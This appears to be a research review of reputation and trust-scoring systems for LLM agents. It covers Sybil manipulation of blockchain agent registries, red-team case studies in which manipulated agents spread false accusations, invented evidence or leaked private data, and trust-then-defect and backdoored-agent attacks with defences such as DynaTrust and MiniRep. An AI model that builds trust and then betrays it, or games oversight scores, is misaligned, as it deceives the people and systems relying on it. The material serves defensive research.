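One possible benefit of shared models is that identical agents could pool their evidence. If an agent is right 80% of the time, five marks measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Forty identical copies with five marks each provide 200 marks, which reduces the error to about 3 points. A new copy would then have a useful record on its first day. But the copies would need the same model, prompt, tools and kind of work, and someone would have to verify this.

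If a firm runs ten agents with good records and nobody knows that they share an owner, it can betray a customer through one of them and keep the other nine records. Hu and colleagues also describe copying a trusted agent by querying it and training an imitation, which then runs under a new name. The copy is less of a threat to a scoring system because it starts without a record, but it could deceive customers who judge an agent by how it behaves.

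### The argument that agents have no stable self

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't work for LLM agents as it does for people. In their account, reputation does two jobs. It informs others about past conduct, and it punishes bad conduct by taking away future opportunities. They list eight conditions for this to work:

- The rated party persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
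- The same parties meet repeatedly.
- Both the party and its community remember what happened.
- Others can observe the behaviour.
- A bad reputation hurts the party that has it.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing someone punished.

People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which lasts, can suffer and is hard to replace. Hu and colleagues argue that agents don't meet them, because their parts can be replaced, their characters depend on a prompt, their memories can be wiped and they are very easy to copy.

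Hu and colleagues argue that punishment has little lasting effect on an LLM agent. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. An operator could write into the agent's context that it has been punished, and the agent might produce a convincing apology, but resetting the context would erase the lesson. Deleting the agent also achieves little, because an identical copy can be running seconds later. Hu and colleagues compare this with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. Courts have long disagreed about how to assign responsibility in such cases, even though the person has only one body.

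### How far the argument holds

The paper reports no experiment, and some other evidence counts against its broadest claims. A score can predict an agent's behaviour well even if the agent has no self. Fixed weights make an agent harder to punish, but they should also make it more predictable, since an unchanged agent on similar tasks doesn't get tired or hold grudges. Hu and colleagues reply that agents' behaviour drifts even within ordinary conversations, and that their components change without notice. Unannounced changes are a reason to check whether the agent is still the same, rather than to give up on scores.

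Some scoring rules also work without deterring anyone. Multiplicative weights, for example, limits losses over a fixed set of names, no matter what acts under each name. If an operator swaps a good model for a bad one, the rule handles it like any other agent that starts to defect.

Agents can also respond to sanctions they read about in their prompts. RepuNet's agents cooperated far more with the reputation system than without it. Hu and colleagues reply that these agents had permanent names and stable configurations and faced no attackers. That is a fair objection for open markets, but many companies run groups of agents under those conditions.

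Two of the theorems that Hu and colleagues rely on prove less than their paper suggests. Cheng and Friedman's result about Sybil attacks doesn't apply to scores based on an answer key. In Friedman and Resnick's model, cooperation continues even when new identities are free, although newcomers must accept worse treatment until they earn a good reputation.

The argument is therefore strongest for open markets, where strangers can change or replace an agent at will. In those markets, a bad score may not deter the agent itself.

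### Punishing the operator instead

An agent may not care about its record, but the person or firm that runs it usually does. The operator chose the model, wrote the prompt and collects the fees, so it loses money when the agent's score falls. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) likewise treats the legal principal as a person or institution, even when software carries out the transaction.

The profit condition for betrayal then applies to the operator. The $2 code reviewer's future fees are worth $40, too little to deter a $10,000 theft. But an operator with 300 such reviewers has $12,000 to lose if customers hold it responsible for all of them. It would lose money by stealing $10,000 through one reviewer, but would still profit if it could steal that amount through each of two reviewers before anyone noticed.

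Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, where the operator is identifiable. They expect it to fail in two stages as agents become more independent. First, when agents hire other agents, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something he neither understood nor controlled. Eventually there may be no responsible person, as with abandoned agents that keep running or agents that pay for their own computing.

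A market can avoid part of this problem by excluding agents that have no accountable owner. Hu and colleagues' own discussion of companies supports this approach. They say corporate reputation works because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs, even though the company itself feels nothing. Reputation could work similarly for an agent whose owner had enough to lose. But the owner's reputation can't replace the agent's own record, because a firm with an excellent translation agent may still build a poor trading agent.

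### What happened in a public registry

The ERC-8004 standard for blockchain registries gives each agent a permanent number, which an identity registry issues as a transferable token. The token points to a file describing the agent and its services, and the owner can change which file it points to. A reputation registry stores customers' feedback under the agent's number, so someone who buys the token also gets the ratings. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not operating on the blockchains studied.

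*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the registries on three blockchains, from their launch in early 2026 to May 13. It flagged reviewers as suspected Sybils when the first money in their accounts traced back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
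| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents with some feedback left | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no file, and the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents. On Base, the top 1% held 54.9%. But some of the largest recipients of new registrations there were platforms that register agents and pass them on to others, so concentration doesn't always mean one party runs all the agents. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 agents had usable descriptions, but there were only 14,530 different descriptions among them.

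The feedback is weak evidence because almost anyone can submit it. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can use a second account to do it. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for a service, but few did. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment the study could link to such purchases, and those payments might have been for something else.

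Manipulation was also cheap. The registry's standard summary is a plain average, and it accepts numbers far outside any sensible rating scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 wouldn't solve the problem. To raise an average of $m$ over $n$ ratings to a target $\tau$, an attacker needs about

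$$\frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau}$$

perfect ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, a single perfect rating was enough to reach 90, at a cost of between $0.003 and $0.06.

Removing the suspected Sybil feedback left most affected agents with no score. Among those that still had other feedback, scores usually fell on Ethereum but rose on BNB Smart Chain, so the suspected Sybils weren't inflating ratings everywhere. Many of them appear to have been automated programs that gave large numbers of agents similar ratings. A shared funding source is also imperfect evidence of shared control, since a sponsor or an exchange can fund unrelated people's accounts.

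The standard's designers warn that the plain average is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and they expect others to build better scoring systems on top of the registry. The study recommends requiring proof of a real transaction, limiting the influence of each funding source and replacing the average with a median, but it did not test these changes. A median would help little for an agent with only two ratings, the average number on Ethereum.

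### Borrowed reputations on Microsoft's platform

An attacker can use an agent's good reputation without owning the agent or changing its model. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models. They could vote one another's posts up or down, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

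In one test, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false accusation against another agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, 108 of them from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. An agent that called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Voting was supposed to restrain bad behaviour, but it helped spread the accusation. The attacker never posted anything, so its reputation was not at risk. A scoring system would have penalised the manipulated agent, or its owner, who had not approved the post.

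In another test, the attacker ran three accounts that posed as independent auditors and vouched for one another. Many of the agents they contacted handed over private information, because their attempts to verify the story led back to the same attacker. One agent added text from the attacker to its own system prompt, so its instructions changed while its name and record stayed the same.

Not every agent complied, and some learned from attacks on others. After the attacks, one agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Hu and colleagues argue that agents can't learn from one another's punishment because they have no shared social setting. This forum provided one, but the agents learned from discussing the attacks rather than from seeing anyone lose reputation.

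Microsoft Research presents these as case studies and doesn't report how often each attack succeeded. It also didn't compare the platform with one that had no reputation system, so the tests show that votes failed to stop these attacks, but not whether the votes made attacks more or less common.

### Tying a name to code and to a person

Several proposals would make it harder to change who or what is behind an agent's name. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of binding. A signed credential specifies what the agent may do and for how long. A cryptographic proof shows that the agent ran the registered program with the registered configuration, without revealing either. A public record links the agent to an owner whose identity an approved institution has verified, and a face scan checks that the owner is operating it.

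The proof of code relies on a short fingerprint of the program, which is part of the agent's identity. A changed program has a different fingerprint and can't produce a valid proof. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can secretly remove or reorder earlier steps in a conversation.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype but tested only its speed and computing requirements. Each proof took 15 to 40 seconds on a laptop-class computer, and a session with three exchanges needed about 160 seconds of computation. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. They did not test whether the system resists attackers or makes a track record more reliable.

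When the model runs on another company's servers, the proof also doesn't show which version of the model wrote a reply. It shows only that the reply came from, for example, OpenAI's server, and that the agent's registered program processed it. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the agent would still pass the check.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks on an agent's model, behaviour, cryptographic key and human owner. The model check uses a fingerprint of the weights, which identifies the model but not the individual agent, because many agents can share the same model. The behaviour check compares measures such as response time and refusal rate with what the operator declared. For example, an agent declared to respond within 200 milliseconds would raise a warning if it took 220. The warning could reveal a swapped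 model that the other checks had missed, but an overloaded server would also trigger it, and a model that lied once a month might not.

| Binding | What it would stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | A stranger using the agent's name without its key | The owner changes the model, or someone steals the key |
| Proof of which code ran | An operator secretly replacing the program | The provider changes a remote model, or the registered program was harmful from the start |
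| Behaviour check | A swap that changes the measured behaviour | A swap or a lie that leaves those measures unchanged |
| Link to a verified owner | An owner denying responsibility, or hiding which agents it runs | The owner accepts the punishment, or someone else manipulates the agent |

Even if an agent's parts can be checked reliably, someone must still decide what happens to its record when one of them changes. Hu and colleagues suggest resetting the reputation after any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory. They describe their proposal as unfinished and say it is unclear how fine-grained the binding should be. If every change caused a reset, an agent that adds to its memory after every task would never have a record longer than one task. The operator of an agent with a bad record could also make a trivial change to return it to a newcomer's score, without even changing its name.

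As a compromise, the system could shrink both counts after a model change, as Johnson's protocol does for inactive agents. Suppose an agent has 90 right answers out of 100, giving a Beta score of 0.89. Cutting both counts to a tenth would keep the score at 0.89, but one wrong answer would then lower it to 0.81 instead of 0.88. A bad record would also remain bad. But the new model would start with the old one's influence, so an operator would need to restrict it to low-stakes work until it had some marks of its own.

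None of these bindings stops a correctly identified agent from turning bad, because its identity doesn't have to change. Hu and colleagues cite research on models trained to behave well until they encounter a particular trigger, a behavior that survived later safety training. Such a model has the same weights before and after the trigger. The attacker that answers 20 easy questions correctly and lies on the important one can also keep the same program, key and owner throughout. A proof of which code ran would be valid for all 21 answers. The link to an owner would help a victim find someone to sue, which may deter a profit-seeker. But a saboteur willing to accept the consequences could register under their real name.

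## Does punishing failures more heavily than rewarding successes help?

An operator that can't tell in advance which agents will turn bad can still change how fast a score reacts when one does. The simplest change is to count each failure several times. In the three-agent example, the attacker gets 20 easy questions right and then lies on an important one, which lowers its log-odds weight from 3.04 to 2.35. If each failure counts as ten, its weight instead falls to

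$$\ln\frac{20+1}{10+1} = 0.65$$

This apparently large improvement disappears when the same rule is applied to the honest agents. Each got 16 questions right and 4 wrong, so its weight is ln(17/41), or −0.88. Because this weight is negative, the honest agents' correct answers would now add to the attacker's majority.

The penalty also does harm if the system weights votes by score. With ordinary counting, the two honest agents outvote the attacker whenever they are both right. With the tenfold penalty, the attacker has a score of 0.95 and the honest agents have 0.29 each, so the attacker wins. It still wins after its first lie, with 0.66 against their combined 0.61.

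On a long record, counting each failure $k$ times subtracts about $\ln k$ from an agent's log-odds weight. A tenfold penalty subtracts 2.30, so only agents that are right more than 91% of the time have a positive weight. An attacker that has made no mistakes yet loses no weight, so its lead over the honest agents grows.

Some systems exclude any agent whose score falls below a fixed threshold, often 0.3. With the tenfold penalty, the attacker still scores 0.34 after four lies because of its 20 right answers, and falls below the threshold only after the fifth, to 0.29. With ordinary counting, it could tell 48 lies without falling below the threshold. But the honest agents already score 0.29, so the system would have excluded both of them before the attacker lied at all. It would also exclude an honest newcomer as soon as it made a mistake in its first four answers, which happens 59% of the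 time to an agent that is right on 80% of questions.

Hard tasks make this worse. Under a tenfold penalty, an agent with GPT-5.1's success rates on AppWorld would settle at a score of 0.38 doing only the easiest tasks and 0.07 doing only the hardest. The operator would lose the agents willing to take on hard work unless it adjusted each mark for difficulty.

### When a failure deserves extra weight

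A failure should count heavily if attackers produce it much more often than honest agents do. Suppose a safety check flags 20% of an attacker's messages and 2% of an honest agent's. One flag multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 10, while a clean message divides them by only about 1.2. It takes about 11 clean messages to cancel one flag, so a flag should lower the sender's score about 11 times as much as a clean message raises it. If the failures are instead wrong answers, and attackers get 25% wrong while honest agents get 20% wrong, three or four right answers cancel a wrong one. Heavy penalties therefore suit security violations much better than ordinary mistakes.

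Heavier penalties can also make up for a judge that misses most bad acts. In the *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) model, an adviser's trust score is a moving average that falls only when someone detects a lie, so it overstates the adviser's honesty. If half of the adviser's claims are lies and the judge catches one lie in five, the score settles at about 0.83. In a Beta score, counting each detected lie five times would lower this to the correct 0.5, but the operator would have to know what share of lies the judge misses.

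People also react strongly to bad reports. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites evidence that an eBay seller's sales drop sharply after the first negative rating, and argues that reputation should be harder to earn than to lose. It also argues that a system should distinguish an honest error from persistent error or bad faith, and that a series of failures is more informative than one. A fixed multiplier doesn't make that distinction, because it penalizes the tenth failure as much as the first.

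### Penalties that grow with each offence

Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested an escalating penalty in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their LLM agents competed as marketers, chatbot services or fishing fleets, and could report rivals for breaking rules. Half of the agents were bad, some fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code and others prompted to win at all costs. Many filed false reports to get competitors removed. Each agent had a Beta score for the accuracy of its reports. The score started at two thirds and determined how much the agent's next report counted.

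With ordinary counting, an agent can keep its score at the starting level while a third of its reports are false. If each false report counts three times, that share falls to one in seven. Under the escalating rule, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, so an agent that files any constant share of false reports will eventually fall below its starting score. Out of 300 reports, an agent can file 100 false ones with ordinary counting, 42 with the threefold penalty and 9 with the escalating one without ending below its starting score.

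In the simulations, the escalating rule separated good agents from bad ones better than ordinary counting in 10 of 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt analysed the fixed threefold penalty only in theory. They also tried a harsher rule that removed any agent after one rejected report. This rule did best in five settings where the bad agents' prompts encouraged them to abuse the reporting system, but in another setting it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents also file mistaken reports.

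The runs lasted only 15 rounds, too few to show a drawback of escalation: the rule eventually silences every agent that makes mistakes, however rarely. An honest agent that gets 2% of its reports wrong would have a score of 0.75 after 500 reports, 0.61 after 1,000 and 0.14 after 10,000. The rule needs a way to forgive old mistakes. Several models did this in Chen's survival game, where they partly restored their trust in a teammate that had failed once.

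### Forgetting old evidence

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old successes as well as old failures, so a long good record no longer protects an attacker that starts lying. With a factor of 0.9 and the tenfold penalty, the attacker's reputation falls below 0.3 after its second lie instead of its fifth.

Forgetting also limits the weight an attacker can build up before it defects. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the attacker's log-odds weight can't exceed 2.40, however many easy questions it answers. If each failure counts once, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time has a typical weight of about 1.10. The attacker can still narrowly outvote two such agents, but usually not three. Without forgetting, about 50 easy questions were enough to outvote three.

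But forgetting also lets the attacker regain trust faster. After two lies under the tenfold penalty, the attacker needs 23 right answers to get its score back to 0.8 with forgetting, and 63 without it. Without forgetting, it takes five lies to exclude the attacker, which would then need 183 right answers to get back to 0.8.

If old marks fade with time rather than as new marks arrive, an agent can recover by doing nothing. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), scores drift towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an agent at 0.1 would rise to 0.3 after 30 days of inactivity. Johnson's protocol avoids this because inactivity leaves an agent's score unchanged.

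*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of recovery in simulations of Cairn, a system in which agents rate the tools and other agents they use. Cairn, which uses a Beta score with a three-day half-life, flagged 95% of the agents that started well and then turned bad within the simulated period. Flagged agents got little work, so the evidence against them faded, other agents started using them again, and Cairn had to flag them again.

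Cairn's ability to identify liars also depended on how agents chose partners. When they chose at random or in proportion to scores, Cairn identified liars almost perfectly. When they used only partners above a fixed score, its detection accuracy fell from nearly 1, the maximum, to 0.07, because low-rated agents got no further tasks that could confirm suspicions about them. Liars without tasks do no harm, so the more serious problem is that honest agents below the cutoff can't show that they are honest.

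Whether forgetting old behaviour makes a score more accurate depends on how often agents change. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, modelled an agent that switches at random between four levels of reliability. Forgetting made predictions worse if the agent never changed level or changed on most steps. It helped when changes were infrequent, but for very stable agents the error depended heavily on the decay factor. A trust-then-defect attacker changes rarely, but it chooses when, so an operator can't estimate the right decay factor from its past behaviour.

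There is little direct evidence on forgetting in groups of LLM agents. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. After each negotiation, the agents reported good and bad conduct, and a Beta score summarised the reports. The saboteur received the lowest score in 86.5% of assessments with a forgetting factor of 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. The forgetting factor made little difference, but the saboteur obstructed deals from the start, so the experiment did not test late betrayal.

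In the main experiments, the saboteur's average score never fell below 0.42, because the agents reported little negative evidence about it, so a cutoff of 0.3 would not have excluded it. The agents also needed instructions for using the scores. In one setting, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached agreement in 35.5% of negotiations when they saw only the scores, and in 66% when they also had instructions.

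### Penalising sudden falls

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for agents that alternate between good and bad behaviour. At the end of each period, the system calculates

$$\text{trust} = \alpha R + \beta H + \gamma\,(R-H)$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average rating in the current period, $H$ is a weighted average of its earlier ratings, and $R-H$ is the change between them. The weight $\gamma$ is larger when the rating falls than when it rises.

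In one test, $\alpha$ was 0.2, $\beta$ was 0.8, and $\gamma$ was 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises. With these settings, one period of entirely bad work lowers the score of an agent with a perfect history from 1 to 0.6, while one period of perfect work raises the score of an agent with an entirely bad history from 0 to only 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making $\gamma$ for falls larger than $\beta$, which this test did not do. If it had, the first agent's score would have dropped to 0.

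A simulation compared the TrustGuard reputation system with a simple non-adaptive score in a network of 1,024 participants, some of which switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. It measured the burden on an attacker as the average gap between how well the attacker behaved and how much the system trusted it. This burden arises when an attacker does good work without yet getting credit for it. With the simple score, it was close to zero. With TrustGuard, it was about three times as high when the system remembered 15 periods as when it remembered 10, though the other weights also varied between tests and may have contributed. An attacker that knows how many periods the system remembers can reduce the burden by matching its cycle to that number.

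TrustGuard can cover a longer history without storing every rating by keeping averages over longer and longer stretches of the past, so that eight numbers cover 256 periods. With a ten-period memory, an attacker that had behaved badly for 100 periods recovered its reputation after ten good periods. The longer memory prevented this, but an attacker could still recover by behaving well for long enough.

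Srivatsa and colleagues average the cost over an unlimited time, so a single betrayal has no effect on the average, however much damage the betrayal does. Their results support penalising swings as a defence against repeated on-off attacks, but provide little evidence on whether it works against an attacker that needs to succeed only once.

### DynaTrust

DynaTrust, by Li and colleagues, is the most direct test of an asymmetric score on LLM agents that turn bad. Once triggered, these agents pass harmful instructions or code to the rest of the group.

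A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another. Clearly harmless ones go through, and a jury of other agents considers the rest. The system picks jurors with relevant roles and good trust scores. Each juror gives a risk estimate and a confidence level, and votes to block if the estimate exceeds 0.85. The weight of a juror's vote is its trust score times its confidence, so a juror with a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 has a weight of 0.45.

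The result then updates the sender's Beta score:

$$\text{safe: } a \leftarrow a + c \qquad\qquad \text{unsafe: } b \leftarrow b + c\,\Psi$$

The score is $a/(a+b)$. The factor $c$ is at least 1 and is higher for critical tasks. The penalty $\Psi$ is much greater than 1, though Li and colleagues don't state the value they used. Since $c$ multiplies good marks as well as bad ones, an agent gains more trust from behaving well on critical tasks than on trivial ones, which makes value imbalance harder to exploit.

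Li and colleagues mixed ordinary programming tasks with harmful triggers at a ratio of five to one. They ran four multi-agent frameworks on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that evaluates each interaction separately. The paper describes this as a 41.7% improvement, but the averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. The paper also gives a minimum of 86%, but its lowest listed result is 85.4%.

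They also ran the system with some parts removed. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model. These averages differ slightly from the paper's headline figures.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 7% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 41% | 14.9% |
| Everything except trust history | 80% | 6.6% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2.4% |

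Most of the protection came from checking current instructions. The trust history added 12 points and cut false alarms by almost two thirds. This is good evidence that a history helps, but it doesn't show that punishing failures more heavily than rewarding successes helps, because Li and colleagues didn't compare that with weighting the two equally.

The extreme case is to isolate an agent after one failed check. When tested, this rule blocked 94.8% of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust, but it flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust.

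The attacks were adapted from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A jury may recognise these much more easily than a plausible wrong answer or a subtle security hole. Jurors can also take part in the attack, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious experts could protect one another.

DynaTrust isolates an agent whose score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a copy that starts with full trust. If the trigger is built into the model, this doesn't end the attack, because the copy has the same fault. An operator could reduce this risk by recording isolations against the underlying model and switching to a different model after the second isolation. Li and colleagues didn't test a fault that the replacement shares.

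### What happens before the score reacts

A penalty can't lower the attacker's score until a judge has marked its first betrayal, so in the three-agent example the attacker still wins the first important question. But a penalty can make that betrayal less profitable. After one lie, the attacker needs 21 right answers to regain its earlier score under ordinary counting, and 210 under the tenfold penalty. If it earned nothing while it rebuilt its score and had a discount factor of 0.95, the gain needed to make lying worthwhile would rise from about 13.5 rounds' pay to nearly 20, which is the value of its whole career.

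A reputation system can also react slowly when an agent mixes good and bad acts. Li and colleagues followed one attacker through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. The attacker's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. DynaTrust didn't isolate it until turn 69, although the jury could block individual instructions before then. In a test of *DART*, the system removed three malicious agents in rounds 32, 41 and 50, after they had taken 12.4% of the tasks.

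A weak penalty combined with a long record can delay exclusion much further. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which protects a memory store shared by several agents, starts each agent at a score of 1 and blocks it from changing the store once its score falls below 0.3. Flagged content lowers the score by up to 0.03, good conduct raises it by up to 0.02, and every signal changes the score less as the agent's record grows. A new agent would be blocked after about 27 flagged items in a row, while an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a score of 1 could add about 290 before being blocked.

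## Can checking the current answer stop a trusted agent's betrayal?

Lowering an agent's score after a betrayal can't undo the harm, but checking each answer before the vote could stop even a first betrayal. In the three-agent example, the attacker's log-odds weight of 3.04 beats the honest agents' combined 2.45. Suppose the check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. By the same log-odds reasoning, passing adds ln(0.95/0.20), or 1.56, to an answer's weight, and failing subtracts 2.77. If the false answer fails and the true one passes, the true answer wins by 4.01 to 0.27. If the two results are independent, this happens 76% of the time. The attacker wins in all other cases, so the check cuts its chance of success from 100% to 24%.

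### How MiniRep adjusts a trusted agent's weight

Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, combines this kind of check with a track record. In their geometry example, three highly rated attackers oppose seven honest agents. The problem asks for the centre of the circle $x^2-6x+y^2+2y=9$. Completing the square gives $(x-3)^2+(y+1)^2=19$, so the centre is (3, −1), but the attackers answer (3, 1).

MiniRep first estimates the quality of each answer without an answer key. Normally, a quarter of the estimate comes from agreement among the agents, with all agents on the same model counted as one source. The other three quarters come from a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to classify answers as right or wrong. The verifier's input includes how many agents gave each answer, so its score also depends partly on agreement.

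Another small model estimates the risk that an answer is manipulative. Its inputs include disagreement with the group, unusual length, attempts to override instructions and false claims of consensus. MiniRep then adjusts each agent's weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{historical weight} \times e^{\,3(q-m)-8r}$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $m$ is the median quality in the group, and $r$ is the risk. Suppose the seven correct answers have a quality of 0.8 and the three false ones 0.2. The quality term alone multiplies the attackers' weight by $e^{-1.8}$, or 0.17. With the log-odds weights from the 20-question example, this changes the result from a 9.13 to 8.57 win for the attackers to an 8.57 to 1.51 loss. MiniRep can also flag up to three of the ten answers as suspicious, which leaves the agents that gave them with less than a hundred-thousandth of their weight.

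Next, MiniRep caps the weight of each clone group and selects seven of the ten agents, from at least three clone groups where possible. Their weighted vote decides the answer. The system then updates the agents' records, using the same estimates of quality and risk. A false answer that passes the checks can therefore improve the attacker's record.

A good record can still get a bad answer accepted if the answer looks plausible enough. Without penalties for suspicious behaviour, MiniRep's historical weight grows with roughly the ninth power of past quality, so an agent whose answers averaged 0.9 has about 33 times the weight of one whose answers averaged 0.6. Suppose three attackers on different models have the 0.9 average and seven honest agents have the 0.6 average. If the attackers' false answers aren't flagged as suspicious and score only 0.2 below the honest ones, the quality term cuts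 the attackers' weight by 45%, but they still easily outvote the honest agents.

### How well MiniRep worked

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on the same three sets of 100 tasks as the conventional track-record scores: mathematics, programming and emotion labelling. The three malicious agents among the ten used seven attacks:

- All attackers give the same random wrong answer.
- They search for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage.
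- They give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion.
- They build a record, then attack on every later task.
- They build a record, then only some of them attack at a time.
- They change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer.
- They change one boundary value or constant in an honest answer.

Each dataset was tested under 112 attack conditions, which covered four mixtures of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents were malicious. The table compares MiniRep's average scores with those of the best of seven other methods, including an equal vote and the Beta score.

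| Measure (%) | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's clear gain is in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. But it was 7.5 points ahead without attackers and 7.6 with them, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing better among honest answers. MiniRep lost 4.8 points under attack, while the Beta score lost only 0.9. The attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.9% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 5.8% with the Beta score, though MiniRep had more right answers to lose. When all the agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep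 scored 35.7% under attack and the Beta score 36.0%.

The checks caught more of the attackers' wrong answers in mathematics than in programming. For five of the attacks, the verifier gave low marks to 98% of the attackers' false mathematical answers, but also to 45% of the other answers, some of which were honest mistakes. On programming, it gave low marks to only 31% of the attackers' programs, and MiniRep flagged 9% of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the checks on the last two attacks in the list, yet MiniRep's mathematics scores against them were about the same as against the others. This is some evidence that the method can handle unfamiliar tampering.

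### Attacks after 30 honest tasks

In the trust-then-defect attacks, the attackers worked honestly for 30 tasks before defecting. Zhang and colleagues report eight such conditions separately, all on programming tasks, with seven agents running stronger models and three running weaker ones. Each percentage point in the results corresponds to one task.

| Attack and attackers | Equal vote | Beta score | Best other method | MiniRep |
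|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| All attack, higher-ranked models | 45 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| All attack, first random choice | 46 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| All attack, second random choice | 45 | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| All attack, lower-ranked models | 48 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Some attack, higher-ranked models | 81 | 78 | 81 | 81 |
| Some attack, first random choice | 78 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Some attack, second random choice | 80 | 78 | 80 | 83 |
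| Some attack, lower-ranked models | 81 | 80 | 81 | 81 |

MiniRep won five conditions by one to three tasks, tied two and lost one by three. Its score was 79 without an attack and as high as 83 with one. An attack shouldn't make a system better, so differences of this size may be chance. But "best other method" means the best in each row, and an operator couldn't have known beforehand which method that would be.

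When all three attackers struck together, the equal vote fell from 83 to between 45 and 48. Honest programs rarely match one another exactly, so three coordinated attackers could probably form the largest bloc. The Beta score never fell below 75, which suggests that an ordinary track record was enough to contain most of the damage. But these attackers kept attacking for 70 tasks, which gave the record time to reflect the attacks. The average over 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a track record would limit the damage from an attacker that strikes once.

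Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the system returned an attacker's answer, which is closer to the question of a first betrayal. In these eight conditions, MiniRep never returned an attacker's program. With the Beta score, when all the attackers struck and at least one of their programs was among the seven selected, the system returned such a program 36% to 63% of the time in three of the four conditions. MiniRep was less reliable on mathematics. Across all the attacks, when an attacker's answer was among the seven selected, the group's answer matched it 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with the Beta score.

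All methods worked from the same stored answers, with no debate, so the attackers had no chance to persuade honest agents. Agents also kept their identities throughout, so the experiments don't cover an attacker that returns under a new name. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test an attacker that knew the verifier and could use a copy of it to generate many false answers and submit the one that scored highest.

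### Judging agents by their messages

In a debate, a defender can examine the agents' messages as well as their final answers. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) give each protected agent a detector, a 3-billion-parameter model that scores the other agents' messages. They trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of messages to score constructive contributions above misleading ones. After each round, the protected agent ranks the others and ignores the lowest-scoring few for the rest of the debate. The ranking doesn't use an agent's record on earlier tasks, so a traitor can't use a good record as cover.

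In the tests, five honest agents faced three adversaries that ran on a larger model. The detector had not been trained on three of the six attacks. Under an attack based on persuasive rhetoric, the group's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. Under AutoInject, which adapts its false content to the other agents' replies, it rose from 74% to 86%. Accuracy without an attack was 97% to 98%. The detector added about 5% to the running time.

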